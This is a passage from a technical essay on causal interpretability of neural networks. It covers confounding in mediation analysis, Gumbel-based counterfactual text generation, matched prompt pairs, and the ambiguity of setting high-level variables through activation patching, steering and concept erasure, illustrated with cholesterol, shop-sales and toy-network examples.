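Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) applied this concern to mediation analysis in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They asked whether a few MLP layers are responsible for a model's toxic output. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a component that responds to politics could be mistaken for one that produces toxicity.

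In their causal graph, the question affects the harmfulness of the response both directly and through an internal activation. The topic of conversation is a confounder because it affects both the question and the harmfulness. The researchers wanted to estimate the natural indirect effect, through that activation, of replacing one question, q, with another, q'.

Patching could have computed this directly, but the researchers estimated it from ordinary runs, much as health researchers use patient records. They ran each prompt once and weighted the recorded responses, giving a response more weight if its activations pointed to q' rather than q. They used entropy balancing to find further weights that made the topic and the question uncorrelated while staying as nearly equal as possible (by minimizing the sum of w × log w). They then averaged over pairs of real prompts, comparing each prompt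 that drew a toxic response with 200 others.

The models were Bloomz 1B7, with 25 MLP layers, and Phi-3-mini, with 33. Both completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and GPT-4 judged 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's to be toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics. Adjusting for topic spread the estimated effects over more layers and flattened the curve of effects across layers, especially for Bloomz, so toxicity appeared less localized. The researchers judged this from the slopes of the curves, without a single measure of localization. They did not test whether switching off the layers they had identified would reduce toxicity, leaving that to future work.

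This is weak evidence that topic distorts the results of patching. The unadjusted baseline was the same weighting method without the topic, so the study never compared patched results with adjusted ones. The method also requires positivity, which fails because each question determines its activations. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they reduced both questions and activations to 25 numbers each so that different questions would overlap more. Their estimates therefore depend on how much detail they discarded. The topics also differed little in toxicity, with rates from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

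The graph is also a problem because a language model receives only the words of the prompt, so the topic can affect the response only through those words. The analysis can treat the topic as a separate cause only because the 25 numbers leave out part of the prompt. For someone who has the whole prompt and patches the model, the topic is one of the prompt's features, and the difficulty is deciding which feature to attribute the effect to.

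### Chance in the choice of words

When a language model writes text, a program called a sampler picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random, according to the model's probabilities. Researchers can treat this randomness as another input only if they record it.

Unrecorded noise matters most when a model generates several tokens. The random draw for the third token, for example, determines a word that affects both the later activations and the finished text, so the draw is a common cause of both. In a collection of recorded answers, a late activation might be high in most of the toxic ones only because a word sampled early on raised the activation and also made the answer toxic.

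Patching experiments that sample each run separately avoid this confounding on average, because the sampling noise is independent of the patch. However, they don't show how the patch would have changed a particular text, since two unpatched runs of the same prompt would also differ.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the Gumbel-max trick to hold the sampling noise fixed. At each step, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's score, and picks the token with the largest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the network fully determine the text. Researchers can then use the same numbers in a normal run and a patched one, so that any difference between the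 two texts comes from the scores.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and take the natural logarithm of each probability as the score:

| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original run) | −0.31 | −0.62 | A |
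| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.90 | A |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.72 | −0.21 | B |

If both runs use the same noise, an intervention that makes A more likely can never switch the choice from A to B. With fresh noise, the second run would have picked B 30% of the time, and a researcher might have attributed the switch to the intervention.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the method to produce alternative versions of student writing. It records the noise, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer unrecorded noise from the text. For each position, they draw a value for the winning sum, draw smaller sums for all the other tokens, and subtract each token's score to get its noise. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so this gives a range of possible alternatives rather than one.

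The answer also depends on the sampler. A different sampler could divide the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. It would pick each token as often as the original sampler does, but could produce a different text after the same intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that no data on outputs, even from interventions, can show which account of the sampler is right, and they defend theirs by pointing to its long use in models of human choice. This seriously limits outsiders, but researchers who run the model themselves can read the sampler's code.

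With the noise fixed, Ravfogel and colleagues could measure the side effects of interventions. They edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then compared its continuations of 500 unrelated Wikipedia openings with those of the original model. The texts still differed by about 10% to 15% in edit distance. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% now placed it in Rome, often with other changes. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

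### Text, tools and other agents

Small differences like these build up because each token a language model writes becomes part of its input. This alone does not refute the argument from full access, because if the noise is recorded, writing 25 tokens is one long computation in which researchers can read and set the earlier tokens like any other variable.

The argument fails when the model's text leaves the program. A model working as an agent may search the web or write to a person, and the reply becomes part of its next input. That reply depends on things researchers can neither read nor reset. For example, a search engine that is down may return an error message, which changes the model's later activations and also makes its final answer worse. Across many recorded runs, those activations will then be correlated with bad answers even if they don't cause them. Researchers may also be unable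 to repeat a run, because the search engine may return something different the next day.

Researchers can replay the recorded replies or let the exchange run again with new ones. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did both in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of two-action games such as the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents could exchange a short message before choosing, they switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages.

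To find out why, the researchers first replayed recorded games, changing the current message but keeping the history of play. This shows how a message affects the next choice, but not what happens when that choice changes how the partner plays. In two of the models, they therefore removed a direction in the late layers that reflected the content of messages, and had the agents play the prisoner's dilemma again from the start with the same random seeds. With the direction removed, the agents switched actions more often. When identifying this direction, the researchers gave equal weight to rounds after each of the partner's two possible actions, because the partner's last action could otherwise have been a confounder.

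Replay measures the effect of an intervention with the history held fixed, while a fresh game also includes the effect that passes through the partner. Lorè and colleagues could measure both because they ran both players. With a human partner or a live website, only the replay can be repeated.

### What control over the inputs can fix

Defenders of full access can reply that these are faults of study design. Researchers write the prompts, can record the noise, and can replace a live website with a copy. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy et al., 2022) provides a formal basis for this reply. It argues that an input feature and a network's output never have an unobserved confounder, because the output depends only on the input features, all of which researchers observe. One example is a network that predicts body mass index. In the training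 data, people who run a lot may also eat a lot, but a researcher can raise the calorie input without changing the miles input.

This works because calorie intake is a separate number in the input, whereas a text has no separate entry for its topic or politeness. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that analysts can usually randomize only whole texts, although their questions are about features of those texts. For example, a text can mention or omit a political candidate's military service in many ways.

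The usual remedy is to use a pair of prompts that differ as little as possible, which works very well for artificial tasks. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a prompt lists two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeats the first entity (e1, a1, e2, a2, e1), so the correct continuation is a1. A second prompt (e2, a2, e1, a1, e1) has the same words and the same correct answer, but the pairs are in reverse order. If copying a head's output from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer a2, the head must carry the position of the pair, because the correct answer was the same in both prompts. Swapping only the attributes tests for heads that carry the attribute.

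Ordinary language rarely allows such clean swaps. In the study by Vig and colleagues, replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the gender but also removed the profession. Researchers can at least match the obvious features. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from lists of associated words, discards pairs of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. This and its other filters leave about 130 of every 500 candidates.

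Researchers who patch activations between matched prompts still need to ask what differs between the prompts. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read medical images and can be misled by a false statement in the accompanying text. It lists overlapping words and unclear images as hidden confounders, and blocks them by patching in activations from a run with the same image and question but no conflict. The patch breaks the link between the activation and the features of the current input, but the measured effect still reflects every difference between the two texts, which may include more than the conflict.

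Language models can write matched pairs in bulk, but they tend to change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score the responses of other models. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a response, it nearly always corrected typos as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effects of sentiment and spelling. They therefore rewrite the rewrite back to the original sentiment and compare the two rewrites, since neither contains typos. They prove that this gives the correct average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of sentiment. The second condition needs checking in each case because it rules out interactions, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues found to be large for some components of language models.

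*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that even when prompts are randomly assigned, the feature under study may be correlated with others, such as the length of the text. Changing a single number can also have wider effects than intended. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had a version of GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied only the prices of 40 products. Raising a product's price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what competing products cost. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 people only fell. Giving the models a description of the experiment's design improved the results for every model tested.

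Gui and Toubia call this confounding, which is correct when the goal is to predict real shoppers' behavior. For someone studying the network, however, the assumed past price is a consequence of the price in the prompt, so it is part of how that price affects the answer. Varying only the price in the prompt correctly measured its effect on the model, but it would be a mistake to treat this as the effect of price on shoppers with everything else unchanged.

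Adjusting for measured features is difficult when those features also reveal the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) illustrates this with product reviews. To find out whether positive wording increases sales, an analyst must adjust for the type of product. But a numerical summary of the review that is detailed enough to capture the product will also capture words like "loved" and "hated", which reveal whether the wording is positive. This violates positivity, the requirement that either wording be possible given the summary. The paper proves that at most R / α of the texts have a probability of being positive, given the summary, between α and 1 − α, where R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in predicting the wording from the summary. If R is 1% and α is 10%, at most a tenth of the texts fall in that range.

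They fix this by masking the words that define the feature before making the summary, which requires knowing which words those are. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, instead make the summary first and then remove the information about the feature from it. Neubrander and colleagues object that confounders also predict the feature, so removing all such information would remove the confounders too.

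When researchers can name the confounder and create every combination of it with the feature under study, crossing the two is more convincing than adjusting for the confounder. Devbunova retrained the probe on test questions and user requests in both rigid and free formats, and the share of reformatted requests that it labelled as tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. The format no longer misled the probe, but the new evaluation used held-out prompts from the same four collections, so the probe could still have relied on some other difference between their sources.

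The reply about study design therefore succeeds when researchers can specify the exact change to the input, as with the calorie figure or the two pairs that trade places, and can fix or recompute everything that change affects. Even with full control over the input, researchers studying a feature like politeness must first decide which of many possible edits counts as changing that feature.

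## Variables that many activation settings can realize

Setting the feature inside the network instead of changing the text does not avoid this decision. An attention head can be set to a given vector in only one way, but many different activation settings may represent a polite request or a female subject. Two philosophers described this problem in 2004 with an example from medicine.

### The cholesterol example

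In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude from observation that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. To keep the arithmetic simple, each kind is either low or high:

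| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Over the whole population, the probability of heart disease is about 0.48. Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The doctor can do this only by setting HDL and LDL, and two combinations give a medium total. Each is a realization of "medium", meaning a setting of the underlying variables that gives the total this value. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore make a patient's risk much lower or much higher than the population average.

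Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets leaves the underlying causal variables undetermined. They consider four answers to the question of what setting the total to medium does to heart disease:

- Give the whole range of effects, here 0.1 and 0.8. They consider this the most informative answer when nothing else is known.
- Assign a probability to each realization and average. If the two are equally likely, the result is 0.45, slightly below the population rate. If the harmful one has a 60% chance, it is 0.52, slightly above.
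- Say "can't tell".
- Give one of the possible numbers, such as 0.1, without mentioning the other. They call this answer misleading.

A randomized trial can still give a misleading answer about total cholesterol, because randomizing who gets a drug doesn't change what the drug does to HDL and LDL. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get a drug that produces medium total cholesterol by raising HDL and keeping LDL low. About 10% of the treated patients develop heart disease, and the researchers report that medium cholesterol is protective. Repeating the trial with the same drug gives the same result. With a different drug that reaches the same total through low HDL and high LDL, the rate would be 80%, but researchers couldn't learn this from the first trial's data.

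This problem arose in real trials that assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some trials found that a higher total reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total. The total also includes a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL. According to *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), doctors usually infer VLDL from triglycerides, another blood fat, and then use it with the total and HDL to estimate LDL.

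Requiring everything else to stay fixed while the total changes doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "everything else" depends on which other variables are on the list. Changing only the total means changing LDL if the other variable is HDL, changing HDL if it is LDL, and changing LDL and HDL by the same amount if it is the difference between them. Spirtes notes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that one drug might change LDL while another changes the total and leaves the difference alone, and that researchers typically don't know in advance which variable a drug manipulates.

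### Determinate effects

Ambiguity is harmless when the effect is determinate, meaning that it is the same for every realization of the value that was set. In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the probabilities of heart disease, to 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for both kinds of medium total, and 0.8 for a high total. A doctor can still set the total to medium in two ways, but the probability of heart disease is 0.3 either way.

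Whether total cholesterol is a well-behaved variable depends on the outcome, because the same manipulation can have a determinate effect on one outcome and not on another. In both examples, HDL also causes an unrelated illness, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium in the second example therefore has a determinate effect on heart disease, but gives the other illness a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the HDL level.

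The second example also depends on an exact equality between two probabilities. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume that such equalities do not occur by chance, so that variables are independent only where the causal graph forces them to be. Under that assumption, total cholesterol could not have a determinate effect on heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines had to modify the assumption to allow for one.

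Overlooking the ambiguity can mislead even researchers who never intervene. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider one disease caused by HDL and another caused by LDL. The two diseases are unrelated in the population. But among people with the same raised total cholesterol, those without the HDL disease are more likely to have the LDL disease, because their raised total is probably due to LDL. From this pattern, a standard algorithm for inferring causes from correlations infers that both diseases cause total cholesterol, which gets the direction wrong. Casini and colleagues expect similar errors with economic aggregates such as gross domestic product, whose components can have different effects.

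Epidemiologists face a related question about obesity, since a teenager can stay lean until the age of 20 by exercising 45 minutes a day, exercising 72 minutes a day, or eating a healthy diet. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, show that the choice does not affect later cancer if exercise and diet affect cancer only through obesity. If exercise also protects against cancer in another way, the choice matters, and in simple models the effect of obesity itself is then only the indirect effect of exercise.

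Exercise and diet are causes of obesity, however, so one can at least imagine changing a person's weight by some other means and leaving both alone. HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol, not causes of it, so nobody can change the total without changing at least one of them. High-level variables in neural networks resemble total cholesterol in this respect.

### From cholesterol to activations

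The obvious remedy for cholesterol is to study HDL and LDL separately instead of total cholesterol. Weichwald and Peters note that the total may be too coarse for a causal model, though they accept that researchers sometimes prefer coarse variables. The equivalent remedy for a network would be to describe every effect in terms of single activations, which is exact, but people want to know about variables such as gender or truth. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that the high-level variables in a network are not generally single neurons or even sets of neurons, and suggests thinking of their values as regions in the space of all activation settings.

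Low-level variables determine the value of a high-level variable, but not the reverse. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives an example from the brain: the exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but making the rhythm present does not determine the firing times. The paper therefore defines setting a high-level variable as setting the underlying variables to any one of the states that give it the desired value. Which state is chosen doesn't matter in that theory, because it groups underlying states together only if they have the same effects. Researchers who start with a concept like "gender" and look for it in a network have no guarantee that the states they group together have the same effects.

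Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this guarantee the abstract invariance condition: two underlying values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects downstream. They illustrate a violation with two cheap insurance plans, one of which pays out on 90% of claims and the other on 10%, so the effect of giving a customer "a cheap plan" depends on which plan it is. They suggest interpreting such an instruction as a random draw from the cheap plans, which gives a definite answer once someone specifies the odds. In their example, one insurer mostly sells the better cheap plan and another mostly sells the worse one. Drawing plans in proportion to the first insurer's sales gives a 74% chance of payment, while using the second insurer's sales gives 26%.

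A network offers far more than two realizations. At each layer, the small GPT-2 has a vector of 768 activations for each word of the prompt. A linear probe reads a high-level variable from this vector by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

z = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + w768 × h768 + constant.

Setting z to 2 imposes one equation on the 768 activations in GPT-2's vector. The experimenter can choose 767 of them freely and solve for the last one, as long as its weight isn't zero. In Llama-2-7B, where the vector has 4,096 activations, 4,095 can be chosen freely. Defining the variable with ten independent probes instead of one would still leave 758 free dimensions in GPT-2. A yes-or-no variable constrains the activations even less. If "female" means only that z is above zero, any activations that put z above zero will do.

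The toy network is small enough to calculate what this freedom does to an indirect effect. Its output is y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × a, and the high-level variable is z = h1 + h2. Start from a run in which everything is zero, hold a at 0, and set z to 2. If h1 is t, then h2 must be 2 − t, and

y = 3t − (2 − t) + 2 × 0 = 4t − 2.

Setting (h1, h2) to (2, 0) gives 6, (1, 1) gives 2, and (0, 2) gives −2. With (0.5, 1.5), the output stays at 0, as if z had no effect. Other pairs that sum to 2 can produce any other number. Each result is the exact effect of a fully specified pair of activations, but "the indirect effect through z" has no definite value. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes the general pattern for a variable that is the sum of two parts. Adding Δ + c to the first part and −c to the second raises the sum by Δ, for any number c.

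The effect in the toy network depends on t because h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it. If y were 3 × h1 + 3 × h2 + 2 × a, every realization of z = 2 would give 6. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves that, for weighted sums, unrestricted interventions have a well-defined effect only if all the components have equal effects.

Even when many dimensions are free, the effects may vary little, because the network may be insensitive to most of those dimensions. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added steering vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to change five traits, such as politeness. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to each steering vector. Classifier scores of the outputs differed by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models,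 which they consider negligible.

That result is more reassuring about random departures from a chosen realization than about deliberate ones. A random direction among thousands is unlikely to line up with one that the network relies on, but researchers pick realizations using rules designed to find such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two of these rules and again found similar scores, even for two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much influence on sentiment.

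### Rules for picking a realization

An experiment that sets a high-level variable has to overwrite activations with specific numbers, so it always follows some rule for choosing among the settings that realize the intended value. Several such rules are in common use.

**Moving along the probe direction.** This rule makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the probe the desired reading. If the current reading is z and the target is z', the new vector is

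h' = h + (z' − z) × w / |w|²,

where w is the list of the probe's weights. In the toy network both weights are 1, so the rule changes h1 and h2 equally and picks (1, 1).

Which change is smallest, however, depends on the units. If a programmer stores h2 at twice its size and halves it wherever the network uses it, the network still gives the same output for every input. But the smallest change to the stored numbers that brings z to 2 now sets h1 to 1.6 and h2, in its original units, to 0.4, so the output is 4.4 instead of 2.

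The rule also depends on how researchers fitted the probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years to activations from Llama-2-7B. They fitted one probe only to minimize prediction error, and others with an added penalty for large weights. The unpenalized probe made the best predictions on the data used to fit it, but editing activations along its direction brought the model's answers no closer to the intended decade than making no edit. Editing with the best penalized probe roughly halved the squared error. Emneby and colleagues explain that an unpenalized probe can put heavy weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, including ones that the network does not use.

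Activation steering usually adds a difference of means to a model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares the difference between the average activations on true and false statements with the direction of a logistic regression probe trained to tell them apart. The researchers scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

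It follows that the logistic probe cannot tell the two edits apart. Adding the difference of means moves the average false statement exactly to the average true one, so it raises the logistic probe's score by the same amount as the probe's own scaled direction does. Because the probe is linear, this holds for every other statement too. By that probe's reading, both edits set truth to the same value, yet in one comparison on LLaMA-2-13B their normalized indirect effects were 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for the probe direction. (A value of 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it does genuinely true ones.)

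The researcher has to choose which examples to average. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identifies separate truth directions for different kinds of statements as well as a general one. Steering with most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while steering with the general direction made it favour them less. The researcher also has to choose which tokens to average over. A common version of the method uses only the last token of each example, but *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports much better results from averaging over all tokens.

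Adding a vector also doesn't fix a variable's value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes operations that fix a value, such as patching and zero ablation, from those that only modify it, such as steering. If a vector raises z by 2, a run that began with z = 0 ends at 2 and one that began with z = 1 ends at 3. To reach the same value in every run, the experimenter must adjust the vector's length for each one.

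Activation patching copies the activations that realize a high-level variable from a run on another prompt, so the experimenter does not have to invent values. But many prompts give the variable the same value while producing different activations. Vig and colleagues took their replacement activations from prompts with the word "man". "Uncle" or "king" would also have made the subject male, but the copied activations would have represented family or royalty too.

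Copying both hidden activations in the toy network from a run with a = 2 and b = 0 gives the exact indirect effect, through h1 and h2 together, of changing a from 0 to 2. Calling this the effect of z = 2 implies that any other pair with the same sum would have the same effect, but copying the activations from a run with a = 0 and b = 2 has a different effect.

Copying less is another option. Emneby and colleagues took pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and copied only the part of the activation vector that lies along a single direction:

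change in h = (v · h_source − v · h_base) × v,

where v is a vector of length 1 and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Everything at right angles to v keeps its original value. In the toy network, copying along the direction (1, 1) gives h1 = h2 = 1 from any source run with z = 2, while copying both activations whole can give (2, 0) or (0, 2). This removes the dependence on the source, but only because the experimenter has chosen v.

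Distributed Alignment Search finds the direction v by training it to make the output after each swap match what a correct change of the variable should produce. Emneby and colleagues point out that good results from this method on intervention tests are therefore unsurprising. The direction still comes from the researchers' expectation of what the variable should do, not from the variable's definition.

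To test whether a network needs a feature, researchers often remove it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) calls these methods concept erasure and contrasts them with copying from another run. The simplest version, projecting out, subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along a direction v, leaving h − (v · h) × v.

Removing a variable is ambiguous in the same way as setting it, because many activation settings give a reading of zero. A normal run of the toy network with a = 2 and b = 0 gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 10. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) leaves h1 = 1 and h2 = −1, which makes z = 0 and y = 8. Setting both activations to zero also makes z = 0, but then y = 4. The measured importance of z, which is the drop in y, is therefore 2 with the first method and 6 with the second. A reading of zero may not even mean that the feature is absent, because for a probe whose positive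 readings mean "true" and negative readings mean "false", zero means undecided.

The table below applies the other rules to the toy network, starting from zero, with a held at 0 and a target of z = 2. The difference-of-means result assumes that (h1, h2) is (0, 0) in all the low examples, (2, 0) in three quarters of the high examples, and (0, 2) in the rest.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
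| Smallest change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest change, with h2 stored at twice its size | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Difference of means | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Copy both from a run with a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Copy both from a run with a = 0, b = 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

### What reading every activation contributes

The alignment map gives a value of z for every pair of h1 and h2, so anyone who can read h1 and h2 knows z. But an instruction to set z to 2 does not specify which values h1 and h2 should take, and reading more of the network cannot supply that information because the network never contained it. Similarly, if a cholesterol trial measured HDL and LDL in every patient, the measurements would show what the drug had done and help to predict the effects of other drugs, but they would not show which drug "set the total to medium" refers to.

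Full access does make the choice of realization visible. The doctors in the cholesterol trial could pick one without knowing they had a choice, but someone who overwrites activations has to supply the numbers or a rule that generates them, and can save and publish what they used. *MURANO* (2026), a software tool for such experiments, shows how much this record has to contain. To reproduce results from *The Geometry of Truth*, its developers specified the layer (14), the position (the final token of each statement) and the vector (the raw difference between the two averages, without rescaling). They obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. The agreement confirms that this particular edit has a repeatable effect, just as a second trial can confirm the effect of a drug, but it is not evidence about other ways of setting truth.

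The theory in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires anyone who proposes a high-level model to state how its interventions work at the lower level. For total cholesterol, this could mean allowing only a specified set of diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL.

Researchers with full access can also try several realizations on the same input, which a doctor cannot do with the same patient. They can therefore report the whole range of effects, which Spirtes and Scheines considered the most informative answer. In the toy network, though, the effect 4t − 2 can be any real number. For example, setting h1 to 1,000 and h2 to −998 gives an effect of 3,998.

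Few people would accept that as a fair test of z. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner require that the changes caused by an intervention not be explainable as mere departures from the training set. If h1 and h2 must both stay between 0 and 2, the range shrinks to between −2 and 6. It still includes zero and effects in both directions, and the definition of z does not supply the limits on h1 and h2 either. In a language model with 767 free dimensions, researchers can inspect any realization but try only a tiny fraction of them.

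## Whether this ambiguity counts as confounding

Setting z to 2 in the toy network can give an output of −2, 2 or 6, depending on which activations the experimenter writes in. Some researchers call this a kind of confounding, in which case being able to read and set every activation doesn't remove confounding for high-level variables. Others say the intervention is poorly defined, which is a different problem. In that case, an experiment on z can be free of confounding and still have no single effect to measure.

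### Four problems that are easy to mix up

In the toy network, y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × a and z = h1 + h2. Input a is a common cause of z and y because it sets h1 and also affects y through the term 2 × a. Overwriting h1 and h2 removes this confounding, as it did for h1 alone.

An intervention is ill-defined when its instruction fits several actions that have different results. For example, "set z to 2" fits both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

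An intervention can also be well defined but have side effects. Suppose an experimenter sets h1 to 1 by changing a from 0 to 1. The output rises by 5 instead of 3, because a also acts through 2 × a. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". *Phenomenological Causality* points out that trying to rule out such interventions is circular, because one must already know the causal structure to tell whether an action affected other variables directly or only through its target. Its example is a box with knobs and voltmeters on the front. To learn which voltage a knob controls, one would have to open the box and follow the wires. Anyone with a network's code can do the equivalent for h1, and can check that overwriting it changes nothing else at that step. They can't do this for z, because the code contains no such variable.

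Finally, several explanations can fit equally well even when every effect is known exactly, as when the two copies of the input tied for the smallest circuit.

Random assignment deals with common causes. It does nothing about vague instructions, side effects or rival explanations.

### Two shops with the same records

The fullest case for calling the ambiguity confounding comes from Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*. They study aggregates such as total sales. For them, an intervention on an aggregate consists of the value to be set together with a probability distribution over the underlying values that realize it. They then call an aggregate cause X and an aggregate outcome Y confounded if, for some value x,

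P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x)).

The left side describes the outcome in cases where X happens to be x, and the right side describes it when someone sets X to x. When the two differ, it is usually because X and the outcome share a common cause. This definition requires only that they differ, whatever the reason.

Their main example has two identical shops, A and B, that each sell two products. Sales of the two products vary independently, so they have no common cause. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose the first product costs 10, the second costs 2, and their sales have the same variance, σ².

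The owner of shop A sets the total by reproducing the mix of products that usually goes with that total. Since both products vary equally, an extra item means, on average, half an item of each. Revenue per extra sale rises by

(10 × σ² + 2 × σ²) / (σ² + σ²) = 6.

The shop's ordinary records show the same slope, so total sales and revenue are unconfounded by the definition.

The owner of shop B lets the first product sell as it normally would, then turns the advertising for the second product up or down until the total reaches its target. Every extra sale is now a cheap one, and revenue rises by only 2. But shop B's records also have a slope of 6, so its owner concludes that something confounds total sales and revenue. The owner can even say what it is, because revenue can be written as

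2 × total sales + 8 × sales of the first product.

In the records, sales of the first product go up and down with the total. Under shop B's advertising policy they don't.

The two shops have the same products, customers and records. Zhu and colleagues conclude that aggregation leaves unclear both how large an effect is and whether the relation is confounded.

Zhu and colleagues explain this ambiguity with a change of coordinates. Two sales figures can be described by their total and one other number, and changing only the total means holding that other number fixed. If the other number is the sales of the first product, an extra sale brings in 2. If it is the difference between the two products' sales, an extra sale brings in 6. Spirtes made a similar point about what "everything else" means for cholesterol. Zhu and colleagues add that the other number behaves like a confounder. It may be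 correlated with the total in the records, it affects revenue itself, and intervening on the total breaks the correlation. The apparent confounding can be made arbitrarily strong by the choice of the other number.

This is a good reason to take the comparison seriously, but two of their other results weaken the case for calling the ambiguity confounding. In the first, the owner of a third shop reaches the target by selling only the first product, so revenue is exactly 10 times the total. The records and the intervention give different results, so this is confounding under the definition, but no confounder could explain the difference. In the records, revenue varies between days with the same total because the mix of products varies. If an unobserved confounder caused that variation, it would still do so after someone set the total, but in the third shop the variation disappears.

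The second result is that the definition can miss a real common cause. Suppose that anyone who buys an item on promotion also buys one at full price. Promotions then raise both full-price sales and revenue. If the full prices differ enough, the owner can find a mix of full-price sales for which setting the total gives the same distribution of revenue as the records show for that total. By the definition, there is then no confounding, although promotions still affect both variables. Zhu and colleagues see this as useful because the owner could read the effect of that mix straight from the records. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the variables have a common cause.

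### Natural realizations

What the owner of shop A did is an example of a natural realization, which is a realization drawn from the underlying values that normally accompany the chosen aggregate value. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with natural realizations, setting an aggregate gives the same result as observing it, provided that nothing confounds the underlying variables and the outcome. For a variable z computed from activations h, the proof is one line:

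P(y | do(z)) = sum over h of P(y | h) × P(h | z) = P(y | z).

The first step replaces the effect of setting h with the outcome observed at h, which is correct only if h and y are unconfounded. The researcher does not need to know anything else about how h produces y.

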